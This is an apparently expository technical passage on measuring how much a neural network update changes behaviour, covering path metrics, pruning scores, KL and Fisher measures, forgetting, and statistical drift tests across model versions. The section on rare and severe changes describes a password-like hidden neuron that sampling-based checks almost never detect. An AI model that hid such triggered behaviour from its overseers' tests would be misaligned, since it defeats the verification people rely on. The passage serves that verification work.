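When some neurons are on in only one of the networks, Gonon and colleagues move gradually from θ to θ′. The route crosses several regions of weight space, and within each region the same neurons stay on, so the easy argument applies. The output doesn't jump at the border between regions, because a neuron that is just switching on or off outputs zero. Adding up the changes across the regions shows that the output changes by no more than the total distance the path products move along the route.

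That total could be much larger than the path metric if the route is a poor one. The toy settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have the path product 4, so their path metric is zero. But the straight line between them passes through (2.5, 2.5), where the product is 6.25, so the product rises by 2.25 and falls by 2.25 again. Gonon and colleagues instead move every weight at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale:

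θᵢ(t) = sign(θᵢ)·|θᵢ|^(1−t)·|θᵢ′|^t, for t from 0 to 1.

If a path product has absolute value a at the start and b at the end, its absolute value in between is a^(1−t)·b^t, which only rises or only falls. Its total change is therefore |a − b|, and summing these changes over all paths gives the path metric. Between the weights (1, 4) and (4, 1), for example, the product stays at 4. The proof also rules out infinitely many border crossings by showing that each neuron's input is a smooth enough function of t. The formula fails when a weight is zero, but the result extends to that case by continuity.

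The bound can lose accuracy when a neuron has a bias. Let v = 1, b = −2 and x = 1, and let u rise from 1 to 4. The neuron is off until u reaches 2, so the output stays at zero while the path product uv rises by 1. After that both rise by 2. The path metric is therefore 3, while the output changes by 2. The metric still has to count the change from u = 1 to u = 2, because at x = 3 the neuron is on from the start.

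### Changes of sign

The theorem fails without the condition on signs. Gonon and colleagues give the toy settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as a counterexample. Both have the path product 1, so the path metric between them is zero. But the first network computes max(0, x) and the second computes −max(0, −x), so the first responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones. The proof's route doesn't work here because each weight would have to pass through zero, taking the product from 1 to 0 and back.

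This error is more dangerous than those that rescaling causes in parameter distance, because a distance of zero could lead someone to approve a model that has changed. Anyone who uses the path metric has to check the signs of the weights first, which takes one comparison of the two weight files.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, always satisfies the condition. Quantization, which rounds weights to a coarser set of values, satisfies it as long as it rounds no weight past zero. A small enough training step also satisfies it if no weight is exactly zero. How small the step must be depends on the weight closest to zero, and among millions of weights some are likely to be very close, so further training will probably change the signs of some of them.

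One way to handle flipped weights is to apply the theorem twice, using a third network m in which each flipped weight is zero and the others keep their old values. The theorem covers the changes from θ to m and from m to θ′, so the outputs of θ and θ′ differ by at most the sum of the two bounds. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), this gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2 for inputs no larger than 1. The true change is at most 1, so the bound is correct but loose.

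### Computing the distance

In a fully connected network without biases, the number of paths is the number of inputs times the number of neurons in each hidden layer times the number of outputs. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 784,000 paths, and adding two more hidden layers of 100 neurons raises this to 7.84 billion. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, at around 10^53, so no one can list its path products.

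We can compute the path norm in one forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output. We replace every weight and bias by its absolute value, feed in an input of all ones, and add up the outputs. No neuron can then receive a negative input, so every path contributes its full product, and the total is the sum of the absolute values of all path products. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) prove this for networks with skip connections and pooling in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*. They point out that we must first replace max pooling with a sum, because otherwise the pass leaves out some paths. Computing the path norm of ResNet-18 takes 15 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor.

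The path metric is harder to compute, because it needs the change in each product and not just the total. But when every weight keeps its sign and either shrinks or stays put, no path product can grow in absolute value. The sum of the individual drops is then the drop in the sum:

‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁ = ‖Φ(θ)‖₁ − ‖Φ(θ′)‖₁.

Two forward passes therefore give the exact distance. Gonon and colleagues state the lemma for any pair in which no path product grows in absolute value, but the products must also keep their signs, since 1 and −1 have the same absolute value but are 2 apart. Pruning meets both requirements, as does quantization that always rounds toward zero. If quantization always rounds away from zero, the lemma applies with the roles of the two networks swapped.

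Rounding to the nearest value and ordinary training both enlarge some weights and shrink others, so the difference between the path norms is only a lower bound on the path metric. If one neuron's path product rises from 1 to 1.1 and another's falls from 1 to 0.9, the path norm is 2 both before and after, so the difference is zero, although the path metric is 0.2. Using the two-pass formula in such cases would understate the possible change in the outputs.

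Gonon and colleagues also give an upper limit that holds for any two networks. It uses normalized weights N(θ), for which one rescales each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have a total size of 1. The path metric is at most

(W² + L·W·min(‖Φ(θ)‖₁, ‖Φ(θ′)‖₁))·‖N(θ) − N(θ′)‖∞.

They leave to future work how close this comes to the true distance.

A third forward pass gives another safe limit. For each weight, let m take whichever of the old and new values is closer to zero, or zero if the signs differ. Going from θ to m only shrinks weights, and going from m to θ′ only enlarges them, so the theorem and the two-pass formula apply to both stages. For any update, therefore,

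output change ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1)·(‖Φ(θ)‖₁ + ‖Φ(θ′)‖₁ − 2‖Φ(m)‖₁).

For the update from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), m is (1, 0.9) and the limit is 1 + 0.99 − 1.8 = 0.19, while f(1) changes by only 0.01. Because m depends on the individual weights, the limit stays the same when both networks are rescaled in the same way but can change when only one is. For example, it is 1.98 between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), even though both compute the same function. Normalizing both networks before choosing m removes this dependence on scaling.

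### Pruning without regard to scale

Gonon and colleagues test their approach on pruning, where the usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Rescaling can easily make this method remove the wrong weight. Suppose a network adds up two toy neurons, one with weights (100, 0.01) and one with weights (0.1, 0.1). The smallest weight is 0.01, but removing it lowers the output at x = 1 by 1, while removing either weight of the other neuron lowers it by only 0.01.

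Their alternative scores each weight by how much the path norm falls when that weight is set to zero. This drop is the sum, over all paths through the weight, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. It also equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to that weight, so one forward and one backward pass give every weight's score. Both weights of the first neuron score 1 and both weights of the second score 0.01, and rescaling either neuron does not change these scores. Removing a set of weights changes the outputs by at most the sum of their scores times max(‖x‖∞, 1).

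Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of its weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth of 90 passes through the training data and trained the pruned network for the other 85. To test the effect of scale, they repeated this after multiplying randomly chosen channels of the trained network by 128 or 4,096 and compensating in the next layer. The table shows the percentage of test images the final networks classified correctly, which was 67.7 without pruning.

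| Weights removed | Path scores, with or without rescaling | Absolute values | Absolute values after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

Without rescaling, the path scores do slightly worse than the usual method at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, though Gonon and colleagues describe the two as equally accurate. The training settings, however, were developed for the usual method. After rescaling, the path scores select exactly the same weights as before, while the usual method selects different ones and loses most of its accuracy at the 80 percent level.

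Computing all the path scores for ResNet-18 took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the absolute values. A well-known alternative, which estimates how much the loss would rise without each weight, took between 51 and 155 milliseconds, depending on the number of images. In principle, rescaling doesn't change its scores either, but it does change the random approximation used to compute them quickly.

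These results are about which weights are worth keeping. Every network was trained for 85 more rounds after pruning, so the accuracies don't measure how much removing the weights changed the outputs, or how close that change came to the theoretical limit.

### The size of path norms in trained networks

For trained networks of realistic size, the limit can be enormous. In the toolkit paper, Gonon and colleagues computed the path norms of standard pretrained ResNets. ResNet-18 had a path norm of 1.3 × 10^30. The path norms of the versions with 34 to 152 layers exceeded the maximum of the 32-bit number format they used, about 3.4 × 10^38.

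Suppose we shrink all the weights and biases in the last layer of that ResNet-18 by one millionth. Every output then shrinks by one millionth, which no user would notice. But every path ends in the last layer, so every path product also shrinks by one millionth, and the path metric between the original and the changed network is 1.3 × 10^24. The theorem still holds, but it allows output changes far larger than the real one.

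The two-pass formula also suffers from rounding error. Near 10^30, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10^23 apart, so subtracting one path norm from the other loses any smaller difference. The pruning scores avoid this subtraction because they come from a derivative.

The path norm is so large because it adds up the absolute values of all path products, as if every path were on and none canceled. For any one input, many neurons are off, and the remaining path products have mixed signs and largely cancel. If two paths from the same input have products of 5 and −5, together they contribute nothing to the output when both are on, but they add 10 to the path norm. Max pooling in a ResNet adds to the overestimate, because it passes on one value out of nine while the path norm counts the paths through all nine. Gonon and colleagues suggest that a bound based on the average behavior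 of the paths, weighted by how often inputs activate them, could be much tighter.

Another option they raise is to square the path products, add them up and take the square root. This version of the path norm is only 250 for ResNet-18 but 8.9 × 10^10 for ResNet-152. It can't simply replace the sum of absolute values in the theorem. If 100 neurons each raise their path product by 0.01, f(1) rises by 1, but the square root of the sum of the squared changes is only 0.1. A valid bound would need an extra factor to account for the number of paths that can act together.

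Accurate networks don't always have path norms this large. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained ResNet-18, and after 19 rounds its path norm had fallen from about 10^30 to about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate than the original. But even 10^17 is far too large for their bound on how well a network generalizes, which is proportional to the path norm and would only become informative at a path norm of around 10.

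The path metric between a model and a slightly updated version is smaller than the path norm, because it counts only the changes. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines a path norm that measures the incoming weights relative to their values before training. In its experiments, this norm can be substantially smaller than the ordinary path norm. But in a deep network, a tiny relative change can have a very large path metric, as the last-layer example shows.

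### Attention

The path theorem does not cover attention, so it doesn't apply to language models. Path products require that each neuron either passes its input along unchanged or outputs zero. An attention head instead multiplies token vectors by weights that depend on the tokens. Lebeurrier and colleagues still list self-attention as future work. The smooth activations in feed-forward blocks are also a problem, because they prevent the path vector from determining the output exactly.

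Bounds on output change exist for transformers, but they use raw weight changes, so rescaling the weights changes the bounds. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) derives one for a whole transformer, including attention. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an explicit constant for the feed-forward part, 6A·(B(N + 1))^(2L+1), where A limits the inputs, B the weights, N the width and L the depth.

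In attention, the closest counterparts to path products are the matrix products QKᵀ and VO, where V and O are a head's value and output matrices. Kim identifies these products as the objects that the head's symmetries leave unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes training VO directly instead of its two factors.

For a single head without RoPE, a bound in terms of these products takes only a few steps. Let A = QKᵀ and M = VO, let ΔA and ΔM be their changes, and let every token vector have length at most B. The head divides its scores by √d, where d is its dimension, so no score changes by more than s = B²·‖ΔA‖/√d in spectral norm. The softmax function turns the scores into the shares of attention that each token receives, and the absolute changes in these shares add up to at most s. The head's output therefore moves by at most

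s·B·‖M‖ + B·‖ΔM‖.

This bound is separately invariant under all the matrix transformations such a head allows, including those that mix coordinates. But it is not tight. With B = 64 and d = 128, it allows a change of 0.001 in A to move a score by up to 0.36. It also covers only one head with unchanged inputs, whereas in a full model the change would spread through all the later blocks.

Some researchers use the distance between such products to compare models. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), two copies of a small transformer started with different weights but exactly the same function and learned addition modulo 47 with Adam, a widely used optimizer. By the end, the relative distance between their query–key products was 56 percent. Since rotating the queries and keys does not change this product, the two copies had learned different attention scores.

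With RoPE, comparing QKᵀ alone can miss a change in behavior. Suppose a head has dimension two, and the query and key vectors for a pair of tokens are both (1, 1). Doubling the first query coordinate and halving the second, while doing the opposite to the key, gives a query of (2, ½) and a key of (½, 2). Without rotation, the score is 2 both before and after. But if the tokens are far enough apart that RoPE rotates one vector by 90 degrees relative to the other, the score changes from 0 to 3.75 in absolute value. The outputs differ even though the query–key products are identical, as with the toy settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A reliable distance measure for a head with RoPE would have to compare the scores at every relative position the model can encounter.

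## Comparing outputs directly

A distance built from weights ignores only the function-preserving transformations that its designers planned for. For example, the path metric ignores rescaling but treats a swap of two neurons as a change. Comparing outputs avoids this problem. Two networks that compute the same function agree on every input, so applying any function-preserving transformation to either network leaves an output-based distance unchanged, even if nobody has catalogued that transformation. Such a distance can also compare networks with different architectures. However, the result depends on the choice of inputs.

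### The average difference over a set of inputs

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define the squared function-space distance between two networks f and g as

‖f − g‖² = the average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over inputs x from a stated distribution,

and estimate it by averaging over a batch of N examples.

In the toy network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, adding 0.1 to v produces an output distance of 0.041 when (u, v) starts at (1, 1) and 4.1 when it starts at (100, 0.01). This matches the hundredfold difference in effect. If the inputs ran from 0 to 10, the 0.041 would become 0.58. If they were all negative, it would be zero because the neuron would output zero for every input.

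Computing such an average exactly is infeasible in general. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko, 2017) proves that computing any norm of the function of a ReLU network with four or more layers is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if and only if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A function's norm is its distance from the zero function, so even checking whether a distance is zero is hard in the worst case. Averaging over N random samples gives an estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

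Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between outputs to within a few percent for image classifiers at various stages of training. This makes sense when a change affects most inputs by similar amounts. If the squared differences have a standard deviation equal to their average, 400 examples give a standard error of 5 percent in the squared distance, or about 2.5 percent in the distance itself. An accurate estimate requires far more examples when a few inputs account for most of the change.

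Benjamin and colleagues also used the distance to stop a network from forgetting. They trained a small network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They stored 1,024 examples from earlier versions, along with the network's old outputs on them, and penalized any change in those outputs while the network learned a new version. This preserved accuracy on the first version better than retraining on the same examples. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation but not synaptic intelligence, both of which penalize weight changes. The stored examples took up less memory than the extra numbers needed for elastic weight consolidation, which take up as much space as 1,465 images for a network of this size.

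### KL divergence

Squared differences suit outputs that are plain numbers. Classifiers and language models output probabilities, and the usual way to compare those is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes y of p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence between p and q, measured in nats, is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between p and q by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies this inequality to averages over many situations.

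KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction matters when looking for new behavior. Suppose the old model took some action in one of every million cases and the new one takes it in 10 percent of them. KL(old‖new) is about 0.11, because it weights outcomes by how often the old model produced them, and the old model hardly ever produced this one. KL(new‖old) is about 1.06.

### The local form and the Fisher matrix

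For small weight changes, KL divergence reduces to a formula in the weights. Let p(y) be the probability that the model with weights θ gives to output y, g the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to the weights, and H its matrix of second derivatives. Expanding the logarithm for a small change Δθ gives

KL(p_θ‖p_θ+Δθ) ≈ −E[g]ᵀΔθ − ½ΔθᵀE[H]Δθ,

where E is the average over outputs drawn from the model's own probabilities. The first term vanishes. Since g = ∇p/p, its average is the sum of ∇p over all outputs, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. For the second term, H = ∇²p/p − ggᵀ, and ∇²p/p averages to zero for the same reason. This leaves

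KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F = E[ggᵀ].

F is the Fisher matrix, which we then average over the chosen inputs as well.

This quantity doesn't depend on the coordinates. If J is the matrix of derivatives of new coordinates ψ with respect to θ, a small step becomes Δψ = JΔθ. Since F = JᵀF′J, as in the argument for information-geometric sharpness,

ΔθᵀFΔθ = ΔθᵀJᵀF′JΔθ = ΔψᵀF′Δψ.

The same calculation applies when J describes a function-preserving transformation, so small corresponding updates to two copies of a network get the same value. This invariance is joint, meaning that the network and the update must be transformed together. It holds only for small steps because the formula uses one fixed matrix F, while the true F varies with the weights.

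The table applies this to the toy network, with uv again the score of a two-class model. At uv = 1, the model gives the first class a probability of 0.73, and F is 0.197 times the matrix with rows (v², uv) and (uv, u²). The last column uses only the diagonal of F.

| From | To | True KL | ½ΔθᵀFΔθ | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | 0.00097 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.909) | 0 | 0.000008 | 0.0018 |
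| (100, 0.01) | (100, 0.11) | 2.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| (1, 1) | (100, 0.01) | 0 | 944 | 964 |

For small updates, the full matrix is accurate. Between the two distant copies it fails as badly as parameter distance does.

### Why elastic weight consolidation depends on the coordinates

Because the full Fisher matrix is impractical for large networks, elastic weight consolidation keeps only its diagonal. After a network has learned task A, the method adds

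(λ/2)·the sum over all weights i of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

to the loss on the next task, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, θᵢ,A is the weight after task A and Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of F.

Rescaling the weights still leaves this penalty unchanged, because Fᵢ shrinks by the same factor as the squared weight change grows. But the diagonal leaves out how the effects of different weights combine. At (1, 1), F is proportional to the matrix whose entries are all 1. Raising both weights by δ changes the output, while raising one and lowering the other by δ leaves it unchanged to first order. Up to a constant factor, the full matrix gives these steps penalties of 4δ² and 0, but the diagonal gives both 2δ². The diagonal penalty also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new axes lie along the sum and difference of the weights, F becomes diagonal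 and the same method gives 4δ² and 0.

In a transformer, rotating a head's queries and keys together mixes weights in this way without changing the function. The same update can therefore receive different penalties in two equivalent copies of a model.

A better matrix would not solve every problem with measuring distance between weights. In *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) treat elastic weight consolidation and several similar methods as approximations to function-space distance. They found that even the exact second-order formula can do poorly at preventing forgetting, because it assumes the network's outputs are linear in its weights.

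One method for ReLU networks records how often each neuron was on under the old weights, along with the mean and covariance of the inputs. It then estimates how much the output differs between the old and new weights by applying random on–off patterns with those frequencies to both. The estimate accounts for how weights in different layers multiply each other, and the method doesn't need to store any examples. On the shuffled-pixel task, it reached an average accuracy of about 96 percent, compared with 84 percent for elastic weight consolidation. On a harder set of image tasks, versions of the method scored between 72.4 and 77.8 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for elastic weight consolidation.

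If the toy neuron is on, this estimate depends only on the change in uv, so it correctly gives a distance of zero between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). But it uses the old network's on–off pattern, so it also gives zero between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which respond to opposite inputs. The path metric also wrongly gives zero for this second pair.

### Limiting output change during training

Reinforcement learning has used output-based limits for years. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, but not how far the weights move. The paper's theorem guarantees that the new policy performs at least as well as an estimate made with data from the old one, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state.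 There are too many states to check each one, so the practical algorithm limits the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. This worked about as well as limiting the maximum in the paper's experiments, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover limiting only the average.

Methods for language models loosen the limit on divergence further. According to *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common algorithms PPO and GRPO replace it with a heuristic that clips the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its old one.

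Fine-tuning also benefits from an explicit KL penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA training left a 14-billion-parameter model worse at general tasks than an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Restricting updates to LoRA's low-rank form evidently didn't protect the model's other abilities. A moderate KL penalty nearly eliminated the decline, and combining it with training on data resembling the original training data worked best. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that penalizing KL divergence on old data prevents forgetting better than training on that data in the usual way. When the old data aren't available, the model can generate a substitute.

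### Measuring KL divergence between language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so the exact KL divergence between two models is a sum over infinitely many texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that the usual estimate samples texts from one model and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each text. This estimate is right on average, but a particular set of sampled texts can give a negative number, even though the true divergence is never negative.

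A better estimate uses the fact that the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities. This makes the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts equal to the expected sum, over positions in a sampled text, of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions. Both models output those distributions in full, so each term can be computed exactly, and only the choice of text is random. Amini and colleagues prove that computing the terms exactly never increases the variance of the estimate. They tested the method on a small model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The divergence was 6.76, and with one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. A popular alternative estimator, with its standard setting, had a standard deviation of 2.54.

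Some researchers compare next-token probabilities on fixed texts instead. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) measures how much a search-specialized model's predictions differ from the original model's on passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Fixed texts make results comparable across versions, but they don't show how predictions differ on texts the new model would write. The paper's measure also leaves out the new tokens added for search and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A model that assigned half its probability to the new tokens could show zero change if the old tokens kept their relative probabilities.

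KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change matters. If a model used to begin 1 percent of its answers with "Sure" and now begins 99 percent that way, that one word contributes about 4.5 nats to KL(new‖old). If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, that change contributes only about 0.006 nats.

One can focus on changes that matter by comparing what the models decide to do. *RADE* (2026) sorts each response into a few outcomes, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorizing an action. It defines drift as the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request. It notes that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer when the outcome stays the same, so someone has to check correctness separately.

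Comparing responses also lets outsiders study models whose weights and probabilities they can't see. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) computes an average distance between the responses of 32 models to the same prompts. For 21 of them, the closest other model belonged to the same family.

### Inputs outside the sample

All these measures describe behavior only on particular inputs. Moving the toy network from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes its outputs greatly on positive inputs but not at all on negative ones, so even a large sample from one group reveals nothing about the other. The evidence is mixed on whether changes in a real model's behavior on some inputs predict changes on others.

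Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a strong link between how much a network's outputs change on a new task and how much it forgets of an old one. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, continued training it on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the earlier network, measured only on digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent, with a measure weighted by the Fisher matrix for the old task among the highest. In language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting on unrelated benchmarks.

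*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the same link on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, a larger KL divergence again went with more forgetting. On another, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six training runs, so this is weak evidence against the link, but it is enough to show that a small change on the tested inputs doesn't by itself guarantee a small change on other inputs.

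### Rare and severe changes

Even on the right distribution, an average can hide a change that is rare and severe. Suppose a network reads 40 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and an update adds

1,000·max(0, x₁ + ... + x₄₀ − 39)

to its output. The new neuron stays off unless all 40 inputs are 1, in which case the output jumps by 1,000. It acts like a password. If all inputs are equally likely, this happens once in 2⁴⁰ cases, or about one in 1.1 trillion, and the function-space distance is only about 0.001. The chance that 3,000 random inputs include the password is about one in 370 million.

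Here the weights are more informative than the outputs. If the neuron was already there with an outgoing weight of zero, the update moves that weight by 1,000, and the path metric between the two versions is 79,000. Both numbers show that something changed, though not what the change does. The maximum output change over all inputs would also reveal the password, but finding it requires searching the inputs, not just sampling them.

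KL divergence can also be small when a model's results change greatly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for results with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the old model's results are heavy-tailed, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average result with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the old one. They study the reward a model earns in training, but the theorem applies equally to the damage a model causes.

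For example, suppose the damage from a response exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average damage is then 2. A new model behaves the same except that it causes damage above one million with probability 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a trillion. The average rises to about 22, while KL(new‖old) is only 0.00015. If we raise the threshold to one billion and lower the new model's probability of exceeding it to 1 in 100 million, the average rises just as much, but the divergence falls to 0.0000002.

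Kwa and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the tails are light, because the change in the average then goes to zero along with the KL divergence. The two reward models they examined mostly appeared light-tailed. KL divergence also rises sharply when a model produces outputs that the old model would almost never have produced. In one of their examples, a model that gave an extremely improbable response 1 percent of the time had a divergence of 13 nats. A KL limit is therefore good at preventing frequent use of such outputs, but much weaker against harmful outputs that the old model already produced occasionally.

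### Small differences over many steps

An agent that writes code or browses the web takes many steps, and each depends on the ones before. If two versions choose different actions in 0.1 percent of situations, independently at each step, they will diverge in 63 percent of 1,000-step runs. After that they face different situations, which may include some that nobody tested. The divergence can be harmless, as when both versions fix the same bug but take the steps in a different order, but comparing single steps doesn't show whether it is.

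Small KL divergences per token add up over a sequence. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event can then change by at most 0.71. At 2,000 tokens this bound reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions.

Guarantees for reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the error term in the classical guarantees grows with the square of the number of tokens, which makes them useless for long tasks. Its own bounds grow more slowly but depend on the largest divergence at any token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound based on the average divergence, which is tighter for long responses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* adds that early tokens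 should have stricter limits, since changing them affects every later token.

A more direct method is to run both versions on whole tasks and compare the results. This measures what the developer cares about, but a task that takes an hour yields only one data point.

### What 3,000 unchanged outcomes show

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 requests independently from some distribution, gives each to the reference model and to an updated version, and finds the same outcome every time. If the true rate of changed outcomes is r, the chance of this result is

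(1 − r)^3000.

This equals 0.05 when r is 0.000998. A rate above about 0.1 percent would therefore have produced at least one change with a probability of 95 percent or more. The test thus supports a rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of samples. To support a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million requests without a change.

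Even a rate of 0.1 percent can mean up to 1,000 changed outcomes a day for a service that handles a million daily requests, and the test doesn't limit how serious any of them are.

The 3,000 requests also have to be independent. If they are 300 requests, each in ten nearly identical wordings, the test may support only a limit of about 1 percent. The requests must also come from the same distribution as the traffic the model will receive. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test distribution, and the updated model handles every such request differently. The sample has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. If these requests later grow to 10 percent of traffic, the rate of changed outcomes grows to 10 percent, even though the limit was correct for the original distribution.

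Language models are harder to compare because they usually choose words at random, so one version can answer the same request differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases. At 2.8 percent, a developer would expect 84 differences in 3,000 requests even if nothing had changed. The developer therefore has to test whether two versions differ from each other more often than one version differs from itself. With 3,000 independent requests for each rate, the sampling error in the difference is about 0.8 percentage points either way, eight times the limit from the simpler test. None of the studies of deployed models surveyed in the 2026 paper states how small a change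 its method could have detected.

Small changes can also accumulate over successive updates. If each of 50 updates changes 0.1 percent of outcomes relative to the previous version, the last version may differ from the reference model on up to 5 percent. A drift statistic that compares consecutive versions, such as the one in *RADE*, would never exceed 0.1 percent. Comparing every version with the reference model would detect the accumulated change, but this requires a working copy of that model.

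## Whether rescaled weights arise in training and deployment

The lopsided copies in Dinh and colleagues' theorems are a practical problem only if training or deployment produces them. Ordinary training tends not to, because the gradient never points in a direction that rescales the weights without changing the network's function. But the software that prepares a trained model for use often rescales weights by design.

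### Training keeps the initial balance

*Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) proves that the loss gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which function-preserving transformations can smoothly move the weights. Suppose such transformations move the weights along an orbit, starting from θ in direction s. The outputs stay the same, so the loss does too, and its rate of change at θ is zero. By the chain rule, this rate is the inner product of s with the gradient ∇L(θ), so the two are perpendicular. Guerrero checked this in a small attention model by measuring the fraction of the gradient that lay along joint rotations of the queries and keys. It was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random pair of matrices.

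For the toy loss ½(uv − 1)², the gradient is (uv − 1)·(v, u) and the orbit runs in the direction (u, −v). Their inner product is (uv − 1)(uv − uv) = 0.

This leads to a conservation law for gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Rescaling a neuron stretches its incoming weights w and shrinks its outgoing weights a, so it moves them in the direction (w, −a). The neuron's imbalance, defined as ‖w‖² − ‖a‖², has a gradient equal to twice this vector. Gradient flow always moves perpendicular to (w, −a), so the imbalance stays constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for every hidden neuron in ReLU networks of any depth. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) gives a method for counting such laws, which shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer generally has no others.

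The toy network has an imbalance of 0 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), so gradient flow can't move it from one to the other. If it starts at (2, 0.1), where the imbalance is 3.99, it ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only positive setting with that imbalance and uv = 1. The starting weights determine which copy training reaches, and the usual starting weights are not very lopsided. A common rule is to draw each weight at random with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the squared length of a hidden neuron's incoming weights is then about 2, and that of its outgoing weights is about 0.2.

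Training can also even out the ratio between layers' squared norms while the difference stays the same. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer network whose first layer began with about 10 times the squared norm of the second and 100 times that of the third. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The gap between the first two had hardly changed, but all three had grown so much that the gap was small by comparison.

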